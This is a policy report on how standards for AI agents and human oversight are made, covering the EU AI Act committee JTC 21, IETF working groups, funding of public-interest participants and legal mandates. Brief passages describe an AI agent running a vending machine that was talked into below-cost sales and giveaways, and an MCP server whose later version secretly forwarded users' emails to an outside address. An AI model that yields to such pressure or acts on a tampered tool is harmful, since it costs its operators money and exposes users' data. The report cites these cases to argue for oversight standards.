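| The science is immature | Committees quickly standardize simple measures such as logs, and take up harder ones soon after researchers find a method that works |
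| Other layers handle safety | A document for some other layer requires each missing safeguard, and products include it |
| The work happens elsewhere | Companies employ many people on agent safety but send few of them to committees |
| Companies fear lawsuits | Companies ask committees to change "must" to "should", mainly in clauses that a court could use against them |

Some of this evidence is already available. The IETF publishes its mailing lists and successive versions of its drafts, so researchers could check who asked for weaker wording and what reasons they gave. They could not do the same for the European committee, which keeps its drafts and minutes confidential. Researchers would also need companies to disclose how many people work on agent safety.

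Changes in liability law would be especially informative, because greater liability could either encourage or discourage organized safety work. Companies have a reason to develop safeguards together if they must pay for harm regardless of what a standard requires. But if they are liable mainly for breaking their written commitments, they have a reason to write as few as possible.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which Nannini and colleagues list among the laws that apply to makers of agents, could provide a test. Researchers could compare how many people the same companies send to safety committees before and after it takes effect, and whether those people argue for firmer or weaker requirements. The result would be hard to interpret, because the EU has also given companies less reason to hurry by postponing the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or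 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The explanations can also apply to different kinds of safety work. Immature science probably accounts for much of the gap in standards for how agents behave. Weak incentives better explain the lack of shared records and stop signals, which need agreement between companies more than new science.

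## Does paying people to take part change the outcome?

Paying people brings under-represented groups into standards committees, and it has occasionally changed a clause. In AI standards, paid participants have attended, commented and led drafting, but there seems to be no published case of one clearly changing a requirement. The European drafts are confidential, so such a change could have happened without outsiders seeing it.

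A funded liaison is someone paid to speak for an under-represented interest or to carry work between standards bodies. Funding such a person is the most direct answer to the problem Olson described. If a stop mechanism is worth only $2 to each of 20 million users, no user will hire an expert to argue for it, but a government or foundation can hire one for all of them.

### What one expert costs

CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who write their standards. Experts also get no travel reimbursement by default, according to *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022).

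Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the trade union confederation ETUC, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that each standard took him two to ten hours a month. The busiest stage was settling comments on a draft. Published accounts tend to give hours rather than money, so the prices in this estimate are assumptions: €60 an hour for a nonprofit expert's time, €1,000 per trip and €1,000 a year for national committee membership.

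| Workload | Hours a year | Time | Travel | Fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft, quiet year | 24 | €1,440 | None | €1,000 | €2,440 |
| One draft, busy year | 120 | €7,200 | €2,000 | €1,000 | €10,200 |
| Four drafts, busy year | 480 | €28,800 | €4,000 | €1,000 | €33,800 |
| Full-time | 1,650 | €99,000 | €6,000 | €1,000 | €106,000 |

Time is the largest cost in every row, so a travel grant solves only a small part of the problem. The estimated hours may also be too low for the committee's current pace. ETUC reported that one JTC 21 working group planned a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 to review comments on a single draft. That meeting alone would take up to 40 hours.

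The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said that an AI standard takes close to five years, and that a representative has to attend nearly every meeting to be taken seriously. At the prices above, following one draft from start to finish would cost about €12,000 to €51,000.

### Public money in Europe

The EU funds the four public-interest and small-business organizations at JTC 21 (SBS, ANEC, ECOS and ETUC). To qualify, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* requires each to have mandates from national groups in at least two thirds of the member states. The Commission funds only one organization for each interest.

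The four organizations could apply for a total of €5.8 million in 2026, according to *Support to organisations representing Small and Medium-sized Enterprises (SMEs) and societal stakeholders* (2026) by EISMEA, the Commission agency that manages the grants. If they spent it all on full-time experts at the price above, it would pay for about 55 people. The organizations had roughly 720 places in CEN's committees and working groups, according to CEN's report to the Commission for 2025, so each expert would have to cover about 13. The organizations work on everything from toys to lawnmowers, and AI is a small part of that work.

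The four organizations can attend technical committees as observers, join the working groups that write the text, and comment at every stage. They can also file a formal opinion on a draft during the Enquiry and the Formal Vote, and the committee has to consider it and reply. CEN received 57 such opinions in 2025, 15 of them unfavourable, but an unfavourable opinion does not count as a vote against the draft. The organizations can also appeal decisions, but Chiara Giovannini of ANEC told the Ada Lovelace Institute that appeals take too much work for ANEC to file them as often as it would like.

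Only national bodies vote, so a consumer group may gain more from a seat on a national committee. The help available for this varies widely by country. The British government pays the travel and accommodation costs of a network of 50 consumer representatives, set up in 1951. An Austrian law created an agency to represent consumers and people with disabilities in standards work from 2023. Bulgaria's standards body invited the country's best-known consumer organization to join in 2025, but the organization declined because it could not afford to.

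### What did paid participants change?

The clearest success involved the main European safety standard for household appliances. A new sentence in the standard stated that people with disabilities could use an appliance "but may need additional precautions". ANEC (2026) reports that it complained to the Commission that this sentence conflicted with the EU's law on the safety of electrical equipment. In December 2025 the committee deleted the sentence and agreed to keep it out of the related standards for particular appliances.

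ANEC had the law on its side in that dispute. It was less successful when it had only evidence, as when an international committee set maximum surface temperatures for appliances. According to Giovannini, ANEC brought data from burns hospitals showing that the existing limits were unsafe, but the industry representatives kept them, probably because safer materials would have cost more. She also said a European standard on lift buttons, written mainly by people from five large lift manufacturers, allowed too little colour contrast for people with poor eyesight. The Commission refused to give it legal effect. These are ANEC's own accounts, but they suggest that a representative without a vote needs support from someone who can block the text.

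For AI standards, the record consists mostly of comments and meetings. ETUC's AI task force met in June 2025 and sent JTC 21 joint comments on the draft standards for risk management and quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. ETUC also chairs JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. The task group held a workshop for invited civil society organizations and the editors of the risk management standard (ETUC, 2025). It also ran the survey of JTC 21's members, and 146 of the 195 eligible people replied.

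ANEC set up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, who began work in Brussels in April 2025 with training on AI standards. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* also mentions a fundamental rights checklist for civil society groups to use when commenting on drafts. ANEC's *List of comments 2026* (2026) shows that it had commented on five JTC 21 documents that year by mid-February. It had asked the committee to reconsider some decisions on the draft about logging, transparency and human oversight. ANEC has not published the committee's answers.

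After consumer groups and others criticized the quality management draft, it failed its Enquiry vote in January 2026. It fell short on both the number of countries in favour and their weighted population, and it drew 1,288 comments. ANEC called the vote close and linked the result to national bodies' worries that, under the accelerated procedure, their comments might have no effect before publication. ANEC had also sent substantial comments, but the national bodies cast the votes, so it would be wrong to credit ANEC with the defeat. The failed vote did give ANEC another chance to get its comments accepted.

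Older results look small. After commenting on a 60-page standard, Saint-Aubin found ETUC's suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini recalled that six years of work on one standard changed one line. But David Filip, who led an ISO working group on trustworthy AI, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that even industry experts are lucky to get one to three lines into the final text. Counting lines is also a poor measure, because one line requiring an agent to show the full price before it pays could matter more to a traveller than the rest of the document.

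Outsiders may have more influence on what a committee works on. Filip credited Saint-Aubin with shaping his group's plan for future standards, including its attention to decent work. In a working group on algorithmic bias at the engineering association IEEE, people without a computer science background had the idea for two annexes, one on how cultures differ over bias and one on how legal systems do. Ansgar Koene, who chaired the group, said the annexes would not have been there without these participants. He did not say whether they were paid to take part.

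AI safety organizations have gone further and taken drafting posts. The AI Standards Hub's profile *James Gealy* lists Gealy, of SaferAI, as co-leader of the European risk management project. He also edits an ISO/IEC document on testing advanced language models, including by simulated attack. An editor proposes wording and answers comments, which gives him more influence than someone who only submits comments, but the other experts still have to accept the wording. Learning what difference Gealy made would require comparing successive drafts, which only committee members can do.

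Under an agreement announced in January 2026, a newer participant, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, can join JTC 21's discussions, submit contributions and advise on fundamental rights. The agreement runs for three years with a yearly review, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA* (2026). The agency has its own staff and budget, so it does not have to raise money for each project. When the agreement was announced, however, the working groups had nearly finished several of the main drafts, and neither side has reported any results yet.

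The committee may also not want the advice that the agency's lawyers are best qualified to give. Several JTC 21 experts told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they avoid interpreting fundamental rights, because they think lawmakers should do it. James Davenport, who represented the British standards body, gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. The law doesn't specify whether the shortlist should have equal numbers of men and women or match the proportions among the applicants, but a programmer has to choose.

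### Fellowships and travel grants

The EU also pays individual experts through the StandICT.eu programme. Its current edition has €4.2 million for more than 300 fellows, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. A fellow can receive up to €10,000 for nine months of work or €5,000 for three months, and no more than €50,000 in total, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *StandICT Open Call 2*.

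About half of the 308 applications succeeded in the first two rounds, which StandICT.eu's *Open Call 1* and *Open Call 2* summarize. The average fellowship was worth roughly €8,700, enough for one expert to follow one or two drafts closely for nine months. Someone who won five full fellowships in a row would reach the limit after 45 months, less than the five years an AI standard can take.

Several fellows work on JTC 21 drafts. Matthieu Grall, an independent expert from France, reports in StandICT.eu's *EU Aligned Contributions to SC27 and SC42* that he has made or prepared contributions on bias and risk management. Anita Prinzie of Belgium reviews the trustworthiness and risk management drafts to make sure small firms can follow them, according to StandICT.eu's *OC#1 2029*. The programme selects people for their expertise and does not require them to represent an under-represented group,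 so a consultant whose clients are large companies could apparently apply too.

There seems to be no independent study of whether fellows stay on their committees. StandICT.eu's *StandICT 2026 OC2 Impact Report* relies on fellows' own accounts. StandICT.eu could find out fairly cheaply by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff, which was 7.04 out of 10 in the second round. People who scored 6.9 and 7.1 were probably about equally capable and motivated, so if many more of those just above the cutoff were still active two years later, the money would be the likely reason.

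At the IETF, financial help has mostly paid for attendance. In 2006 the Internet Society began bringing engineers from developing countries to IETF meetings. The IETF's sister organization for research offers travel grants to early-career academics from under-represented groups, and people who can't afford the fee for remote participation can ask the IETF to waive it. No published study seems to compare recipients with similar people who got no grant. Attending one meeting is unlikely to give someone the experience that IETF chairs typically have.

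| Support | Who gets it | What it pays for | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU grants under Regulation 1025/2012 | Four organizations | Staff, experts and other running costs | Renewed by regular calls |
| StandICT.eu | Individual experts | Time spent on standards | Three or nine months |
| British consumer network | Volunteer representatives | Travel, training and research | Open-ended |
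| IETF travel grants | Newcomers and academics | Attendance | Usually one meeting |

Neither MCP nor A2A has anything like the European grants. Regulation 1025/2012 requires only the recognized European standards bodies to facilitate participation by the four organizations. A nonprofit that joins the foundation behind both protocols has to pay for its own expert.

### Independence and numbers

A liaison organization may hesitate to criticize its funder. The Commission requests the AI Act standards, checks them and funds four of the organizations that comment on them. Its 2026 call also asked these organizations to support the Commission's work programmes and competitiveness strategy. ANEC has nevertheless warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness, and it wants to replace the system of outside consultants that the Commission uses to assess standards in other fields. ANEC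 can therefore disagree with the Commission in public, but it may have held back other criticisms.

Having several funders reduces the risk. The European AI & Society Fund, which is backed by private foundations, paid for ANEC's task force, and the Mercator Foundation paid for an earlier AI project. But private grants tend to last a year or two. Mercator's support began in 2022 and ended in 2024, before the main drafts were finished.

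The choice of who gets public money is harder to defend. EU funding requires mandates from two thirds of member states, and none of the civil society groups at the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshop had them. Groups can also apply to CEN and CENELEC for liaison status, which lets them attend without funding. That requires member organizations in at least four countries, which fewer than a quarter of the groups surveyed had. A small institute that studies how agents fail would probably not qualify under either rule, however useful its expertise.

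A single expert may also face a whole team from one company. Saint-Aubin said that even the publicly funded organizations lack the people to join every working group of a committee. ANEC's task force partly solves this, because its members come from eight countries and can raise the same point in eight national committees. Large companies do the same when they place employees in several delegations. The task force is also a bloc, though an openly declared one, and it has only nine members, about one for each draft it has to cover.

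More money would not immediately produce more experts. Saint-Aubin thought that few trade unionists were willing and able to do standards work, and that people who tried it without training often gave up. After Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress organized a training session, several of her colleagues were interested enough to attend a workshop. Giovannini concluded that governments should either fund public-interest groups far better or stop using standards to carry out public policy.

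### Do AI tools help small groups more?

AI can reduce the time an expert spends reading, translating and drafting, but not the time she spends in meetings. Suppose she spends ten hours a month on a draft, four of them in meetings. If AI halves the other six, she needs only seven hours, so she can follow ten drafts in the time seven used to take. A company's team saves the same proportion of its time, so it keeps its advantage in numbers.

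The saving disappears if other people use AI to write twice as much. The expert then reads each page in half the time but has twice as many pages, so the work takes ten hours again. The company can divide the extra reading among four people. Nottingham's warning about a flood of drafts at the IETF suggests that AI is already increasing the amount of text to some extent.

Small groups could still gain more when they first join. Towers, who had no team of colleagues to ask, found that missing one meeting can leave an inexperienced representative confused about what is under discussion. Nottingham has released a free tool that lets a language model search the IETF's drafts, mailing lists and meeting records. A newcomer can use it to find out why a topic is contentious or which objections a proposal is likely to meet. This may allow a charity that previously could not follow the work at all to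 take part.

Such a tool is harder to use at JTC 21, where drafts and discussions are confidential. Members may not be allowed to upload them to an outside AI service, and a small organization is less likely than Microsoft to run a capable model on its own computers.

With AI, a group without an expert can now produce competent comments in an afternoon, but someone still has to argue for them when the committee goes through 1,288 others. Nottingham's guidelines for AI-assisted contributions require the person who sends one to understand it and be able to defend it. No one seems to have measured whether AI has changed the balance between small and large participants. But AI saves time on reading and writing, and the representatives who described their work to the Ada Lovelace Institute put at least as much weight on attending every meeting.

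## Does requiring safety standards by law or rule work?

Requirements work best when a usable standard already exists and someone checks compliance. They are less reliable for getting a new standard written. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for a set of standards to support the AI Act, including one on human oversight. By late October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published.

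People use the word "mandate" for four different things:

| Requirement | Who has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An order to write a standard | A standards body | The Commission's request for AI Act standards |
| A rule that every document discuss a risk | Authors of standards | The IETF's "Security Considerations" sections |
| A duty to use a standard | Companies or public agencies | The US order that federal websites support HTTPS |
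| A power to write the rules directly | A public authority | "Common specifications" under the AI Act |

### Ordering a standard

CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's order, M/593, and their committee JTC 21 writes the standards. The order covers risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the law. The AI Act was still a proposal when the Commission issued M/593, so it issued an amended order, M/613, in June 2025.

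An order like this determines what a standard is about but not its technical content. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it checks whether a standard fits the law but is "not empowered to interfere" in the technical content beyond that. For example, the AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or similar means. The Commission could reject a standard that left this out, but it could not dictate how many seconds an agent may take to stop.

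The order also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small businesses and civil society groups to participate effectively, but this duty does not set a quota for any group. In August 2025, the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, so it would also find it hard to check the balance between employers.

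JTC 21 has missed both deadlines. The dates below come mainly from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) and the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat.

| Date | Standards | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission issues M/593, with a deadline of April 2025 | Still a proposal |
| July 2024 | | Published |
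| June 2025 | Commission issues M/613, with a deadline of August 2026 | |
| June 2026 | | Lawmakers postpone the high-risk obligations |
| August 2026 | JTC 21 misses the second deadline | Original start of most high-risk obligations |
| October 2026 | Quality management standard published; the rest still in development | |
| December 2027 | | High-risk obligations start for uses such as recruitment |
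| August 2028 | | High-risk obligations start for AI in regulated products |

CEN-CENELEC aimed to finish the main standards by the last quarter of 2026, using a small drafting group it set up in 2025. That target now looks hard to meet, and each finished standard still needs the Commission's approval before it has legal effect.

The deadlines were probably unrealistic. The Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), but it first gave JTC 21 less than two. The quality management standard was quick by comparison, coming out three years and five months after the order even though it failed its Enquiry vote in January. The second deadline fell in the month when most high-risk obligations were due to start, so companies would have had almost no time to prepare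 even if JTC 21 had met it.

European Parliament Research notes that lawmakers gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk obligations. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were more cosmetic than real. Someone who wants strict rules could instead object that the postponement rewards any company that would rather not have the rules at all.

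In November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the obligations even more closely to the standards. They would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. This would have given committee members some control over when the law applied to their own employers. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. If the standards are late again, companies will have to show compliance without them, so the companies on the committee now have more reason to finish.

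The order seems to have affected which subjects JTC 21 covers more than how fast it works. Nobody ordered the IETF to work on tracing agents' actions, and it declined the AUDIT session. JTC 21 could not drop human oversight so easily, because the Commission had asked for it by name. Without the order, JTC 21 might still have written about oversight, but perhaps only as advice, like the document ISO and the IEC are drafting. The order also gave the Commission grounds to reject the international management standard that American technology companies had favoured.

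### What the order misses about agents

The Commission issued M/593 before companies used agents widely, and some of the topics it covers suit agents poorly. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. The agent found suppliers and responded to what employees wanted, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to anyone who asked. A later version ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

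Any one of those discounts could have been sensible, so a test that scores an agent's answers one at a time might have missed the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's performance measures of accuracy, consistency and robustness poorly suit systems that act over long periods. If a government orders standards while methods are immature, those standards may require companies to spend money on the wrong accuracy test for years.

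The order is also limited to high-risk systems, so it would probably not cover an agent that books travel. A separate order on cybersecurity, M/606, supports the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to products with digital elements. CEN and CENELEC count 41 topics under that order in their annual report for 2025. It could cover an agent that a company sells as software, even if nobody considers the agent high-risk. EU orders for security standards therefore cover a much wider range of products than those for human oversight standards.

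The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, which most agents run on. It refers companies to a voluntary code of practice instead.

### Making every author discuss a risk

The IETF has required a section on security in every RFC since at least 1993. For years many authors satisfied the rule with a single sentence: "Security issues are not discussed in this memo." In 2003, official guidelines by Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver acknowledged that these sections had historically been "relatively weak". Since then authors have had to explain which attacks they considered, which they left out and why, and what risks remain for users.

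No published study seems to have measured whether these sections change designs or only add text. This would be difficult to measure well, because an author who has to write about eavesdropping may notice a flaw and fix it before posting the draft, so outsiders would not see the change. A careful author might also have written a good section and designed a secure protocol even without the rule. But the IETF keeps every version of its drafts, so researchers could find drafts whose security section a reviewer criticized, and check whether the next version changed the protocol or only the section.

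A weakness can remain largely unfixed for years after it is documented. In 2006 the IETF published a document on the vulnerabilities of BGP, the protocol that networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. A network can announce addresses that belong to someone else and receive their traffic. The main remedy for this has only recently reached about half of its potential coverage, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

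A similar rule for agents could require a section on human oversight. Agentproto's session protocol would then have to explain who can cancel a task, what happens if one agent ignores the cancellation, and what record remains. If it didn't cover ignored cancellations, a traveller could cancel her hotel and still be charged for it. Writing the section would take perhaps a day.

Authors could easily satisfy the rule with empty text, especially now that a language model can write a plausible page in seconds. The rule would help most if someone with the authority to block a document read the section, as happened when an IETF steering group member objected to the weak security wording in DAWN's charter. The rule suits an immature field because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular method and lets authors admit that no good solution exists yet.

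### How encrypted web connections spread

HTTPS shows what happens when an existing standard becomes mandatory. Without it, someone on the same network can read or alter a web page on its way to the user. But outside payments, where the card industry required encryption, most websites had little to gain from HTTPS. Certificates, which prove that a site is genuine, cost money and were hard for even specialists to install.

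Three changes came within a few years of each other. In June 2015 the US government ordered federal agencies to support HTTPS on all their public websites by the end of 2016. In December 2015 the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to the public, with software that installs them automatically. Browsers also began warning users about unencrypted sites, and in July 2018 Google's Chrome started labelling all of them "not secure".

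Bucknall and colleagues credit all three changes but do not estimate how much each contributed. The federal order probably had little direct effect on the wider web. It covered only a tiny fraction of the world's websites, and half of the most popular sites were still unencrypted by default in 2017, after the order's deadline had passed. The card industry's rule had also been in force for years without leading other websites to encrypt.

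The federal order could still have helped indirectly, for example by giving engineers experience they took to other jobs. To measure its direct effect, researchers could compare federal websites with similar sites the order didn't cover. Suppose federal sites went from 40% encrypted to 90% in two years, while state government sites went from 40% to 60%. Both groups had access to free certificates and faced browser warnings, so the order would account for about 30 points of the 50-point increase.

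The effects of free certificates and browser warnings are harder to separate, because each made the other more effective. In an invented example, encryption is worth $20 a year to the owner of a small website, but costs $200 a year with a paid certificate and $30 with a free one. A browser warning would drive away customers worth $50.

| Situation | Gain from encrypting | Cost | Does the owner encrypt? |
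|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $20 | $200 | No |
| Free certificate only | $20 | $30 | No |
| Warning only | $70 | $200 | No |
| Both | $70 | $30 | Yes |

A $200 fine would also persuade the owner without either change, but only if someone had the authority to impose it and checked the site.

### DNSSEC and RPKI

DNSSEC adds signatures to the Domain Name System so that a computer can check that nobody has forged a website's address. It dates from 2005. In August 2008, the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to adopt it by the end of 2009, but the order did not lead to wide adoption elsewhere, and fewer than 10% of domains use it. Like HTTPS, DNSSEC had a federal order, but browsers never warned people about unsigned domains. A mistake in the setup can also take a website offline. The limited adoption of DNSSEC suggests that the federal order for HTTPS would not have led to wide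 adoption by itself either.

RPKI protects against false BGP announcements. The owner of a block of internet addresses publishes a signed statement of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match. RPKI has spread further than DNSSEC, although the IETF published RPKI's main documents only in 2012. One likely reason is that several of the largest networks began rejecting false announcements around 2019 and 2020, so an owner who signs now gets immediate protection on those networks. These networks promoted RPKI in roughly the same way that browsers promoted HTTPS, by changing the default behavior of their own systems.

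The adoption figures for the three technologies are not strictly comparable because they count different units (websites, domains and address blocks). The technologies also differ in how hard they are to adopt and who benefits, so three cases can't prove which policy works.

Requiring a standard can also fail completely. From 1990, US federal agencies buying network equipment had to ask for products based on Open Systems Interconnection. TCP/IP was already working and spreading, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. Similar requirements in Europe faded too. An official choosing an agent protocol today could make the same mistake, because MCP is two years old and changes every few months.

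### Applying this to agents

Bucknall and colleagues suggest an MCP equivalent for each HTTPS measure. Someone could offer free, automatic scanning and certification of MCP servers. The official development kits could warn users when an agent connects to a server that nobody has checked. Governments and large companies could require certification for critical servers.

The certificates would have to cover every new version of a server. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that worked properly for 15 versions. Its developer then added hidden code that sent a copy of each email to an outside address. A check of the first version would have found nothing wrong, and a certificate might have made people trust the server more.

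Bucknall and colleagues point out that these measures can speed up adoption of a security feature only once a protocol defines it, and many critical features are still missing from MCP. The gap is larger for human oversight. A government agency could require its suppliers to give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, because standards for this exist, but it could not yet require a common stop signal that works across companies, because nobody has written a standard for one.

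### When the Commission writes the rules itself

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", technical rules with much the same legal effect as harmonised standards. The Commission may use this power if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. It must also be the case that no suitable standard is available or expected within a reasonable time. If one arrives later, the Commission has to repeal the specifications it replaces.

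The Commission does not appear to have used this power for the AI Act. JTC 21's missed deadlines would satisfy one condition, but the Commission could hardly claim that no standards were coming while its own officials were commenting on the drafts. The power may be more useful as a threat, because a company that wants a say in the rules has a reason to settle its disputes at JTC 21 if officials would otherwise write the rules without it.

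CEN and CENELEC (2025) object that common specifications can be less transparent and less practical, because independent experts from different groups have less say in them. They want the Commission to use common specifications only in exceptional cases. They sell standards, so they have a commercial interest in this. Their transparency argument is also weak for AI, because JTC 21 keeps its own drafts and minutes confidential. Their point about expertise is stronger, because writing technical rules would take more people than the dozen or so officials who reviewed JTC 21's drafts.

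Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, says it is still unresolved how officials could reuse parts of existing standards without infringing copyright. The brief also warns of fragmentation if the EU extends common specifications to more laws before it reforms the whole system. Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that in March 2026 lawmakers were negotiating a separate proposal to extend them to products such as machinery and batteries.

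The code of practice for general-purpose models is the closest test of whether a public authority can organize such work quickly. Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. It was about two months late, compared with well over a year for most of the JTC 21 standards. But the code is less detailed than technical standards, and following it does not give companies a presumption of compliance.

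Public rules can also be badly designed, like the government standards that Cheit judged too strict. But the oxygen sensor for gas heaters is one of the few cases where a public requirement clearly led a private committee to adopt a safety measure it had resisted.

### The reform of Europe's standards law

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law to replace Regulation 1025/2012. It would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests and clarify when common specifications may serve as a fallback. EUbusiness reports that the Commission expects the average time for a standard to fall from six years to four. Even at that speed, a standard requested in May 2023 would not be ready until 2027.

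The proposal would also allow interim documents to help companies show compliance while the full standard is being written. This could work well for agent standards, because a committee could publish a provisional method for testing whether an agent stops when told to, then replace it when researchers find a better one. Companies would have a method to follow in the meantime, and fewer people would treat an immature method as final.

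Another change would let the EU use more technical specifications from outside the official standards bodies, under certain conditions. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects open-source organizations to benefit significantly. She works for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. For agents, these specifications might eventually include documents from the IETF or the Agentic AI Foundation. If MCP gained legal weight this way, two Anthropic employees would have the final say over a text that European companies had a legal reason to follow. The conditions should therefore cover how an outside body makes decisions as well as the quality of its documents.

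The proposed regulation would give the European and national standards bodies stronger duties to ensure effective participation by small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, small-business groups welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation.

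The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. In their annual report, CEN and CENELEC expected a final agreement by the end of 2027. The first high-risk obligations start that December, so the reform will probably come too late for the standards JTC 21 is now writing.

### Which requirement suits agents?

The best choice depends on how mature the technology is. Large buyers can now require existing standards for identity and access. These requirements are quick to introduce and easy to change in the next contract. They could also cover agents that the AI Act does not treat as high-risk, such as one that books travel for a company's employees.

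Shared records and stop signals are good candidates for an order to write a standard, because companies have little reason to develop them on their own and the science is mostly familiar. The order should describe the required function concretely. "A user can halt a task that several companies' agents share" would be harder to satisfy with vague text than "appropriate human oversight". The order also needs a realistic deadline and a public authority ready to write the rules if the committee fails, because otherwise companies that dislike the standard can simply wait.

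An order also makes whoever is already on the committee more important, and large companies can usually send more people at short notice than charities can. The Commission could reduce this advantage by paying for outside experts from the day it issues the order, and by publishing who employs the experts.

How an agent plans and makes decisions is the least mature subject, so a detailed legal requirement would probably be out of date before companies adopted it. Requiring authors to discuss the risk is more suitable, as long as a reviewer can send back a document that does not discuss it adequately.

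## Do review groups that span several committees work?

A group that reviews many committees' documents for a single concern, such as security, can work well within one standards body, especially if someone who reads its findings can hold up a document, as is the case for the IETF's security reviewers. Nobody has comparable authority across the IETF, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) and the formal standards bodies, so a group that checked how agent standards handle human oversight would need a separate agreement with each.

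### A cancellation that falls between groups

Suppose the traveller's agent has passed her Lisbon hotel booking to a travel agency's agent, and she then tells her own agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. Three IETF working groups and one proposed group could each specify part of how the agents handle her request.

| Group | Its part in the cancellation |
|---|---|
| DAWN | The address of the agency's agent |
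| WIMSE | Proof that the request comes from the traveller's agent |
| OAuth | The agency's agent's permission to charge her card |
| agentproto (proposed) | The cancellation message |

If the agency's agent is offline, the cancellation message doesn't arrive. The agent comes back online ten minutes later, with a permission that is valid for another hour, and books the hotel. The address was correct, the identities were genuine, the payment was within the permission, and the message had the right format. Every group's standard worked, but the traveller still has to pay for a room she cancelled. To prevent this, one of the groups would have to write a rule that a cancellation also ends the permission, and each can reasonably think that another group should do it.

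Pamela Dingle raised a similar problem at the agentproto session in July. According to the IETF minutes, she said that starting a session is easy but revoking one is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available. Naveed Ihsanullah had suggested a remedy two days earlier at the DAWN session. According to that session's minutes, he wanted the group to list the identity and accountability properties its work depends on, and to state whether DAWN or another group is responsible for each one, before starting on the protocol.

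DAWN's approved charter does not require such a list. It lets the group work on all the documents in parallel and delay the architecture document until the protocol is stable. Engineers could therefore settle the design before they discover a task that nobody owns.

### Coordination by charter

The IETF charter for DAWN commits the group to coordinate with WIMSE, OAuth and other groups such as agentproto, and with outside bodies "as necessary". It does not name a person to coordinate, set a date or include a process for handling disagreements.

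IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), a set of slides by the agentproto organizers, proposes a more definite procedure. Their group would identify a gap, present the requirement to the responsible group and use whatever that group produced. The responsible group would decide whether to change its own protocol. This suits a request for a new OAuth feature, because it is clear which group should receive it. It is less useful for the cancelled hotel, because someone first has to notice the gap and work out which group is responsible. The procedure also has no next step if the other group refuses.

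Coordination between organizations is looser. MCP's interest group on agents plans to consult other MCP groups about tasks, transport, events, skills, authorization, metadata and outside interoperability, according to the MCP website. Human oversight is not on the list. The IETF's "catalist" session in March 2026 was broader. The Internet Society describes it as an effort to summarize work at W3C, 3GPP and the Linux Foundation and identify what the IETF could take on. But its organizers did not intend to form a working group, so nobody had a continuing duty to update the summary or pursue the gaps.

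### The IETF's security reviewers

The IETF's security directorate is a standing group that reviews other groups' drafts. Its members are the chairs of the security working groups and volunteers chosen for their expertise. According to the IETF's description of its security area, software assigns a reviewer to a typical draft during the final IETF-wide comment period and again before the steering group's meeting. A working group can also ask for an early review or a security adviser.

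The IETF's guide for these reviewers says there are about 50 of them and about 20 documents to review each month, so each reviewer gets a new document every two to three months and normally stays with it until the end. The reviewer grades the draft on a scale from "Ready" to "Not ready". The reviews are mainly meant to help the area directors, the steering group members who oversee each subject, decide which drafts need their attention. The guide calls improving the documents an important but "clearly secondary" purpose.

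A negative review cannot block a draft, but an area director who agrees with it can. Under the steering group's voting rules (IESG, 2025), a single "Discuss" vote holds up a document, and the director who casts it must explain the problem in writing. If the document comes back to a second meeting and no other director supports the objection, the group can approve the document anyway. If the group is deadlocked, its chair can call a vote in which the document needs two thirds in favour and no more than two against.

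An IETF list of these overrides since 2015 has only one entry, from November 2017. This suggests that a determined director can usually get an answer, although the list does not show how often directors dropped their objections under pressure.

Most of these reviews happen late, when changes are harder to make. A working group may have spent two years on a protocol before the automatic review. Early reviews reduce the problem but can be hurried. IETF's *Review request* (2026), for example, is dated 7 January and gives a deadline of 23 January for a security review. The draft was already in its fourth version, and other specialist teams had reviewed the second.

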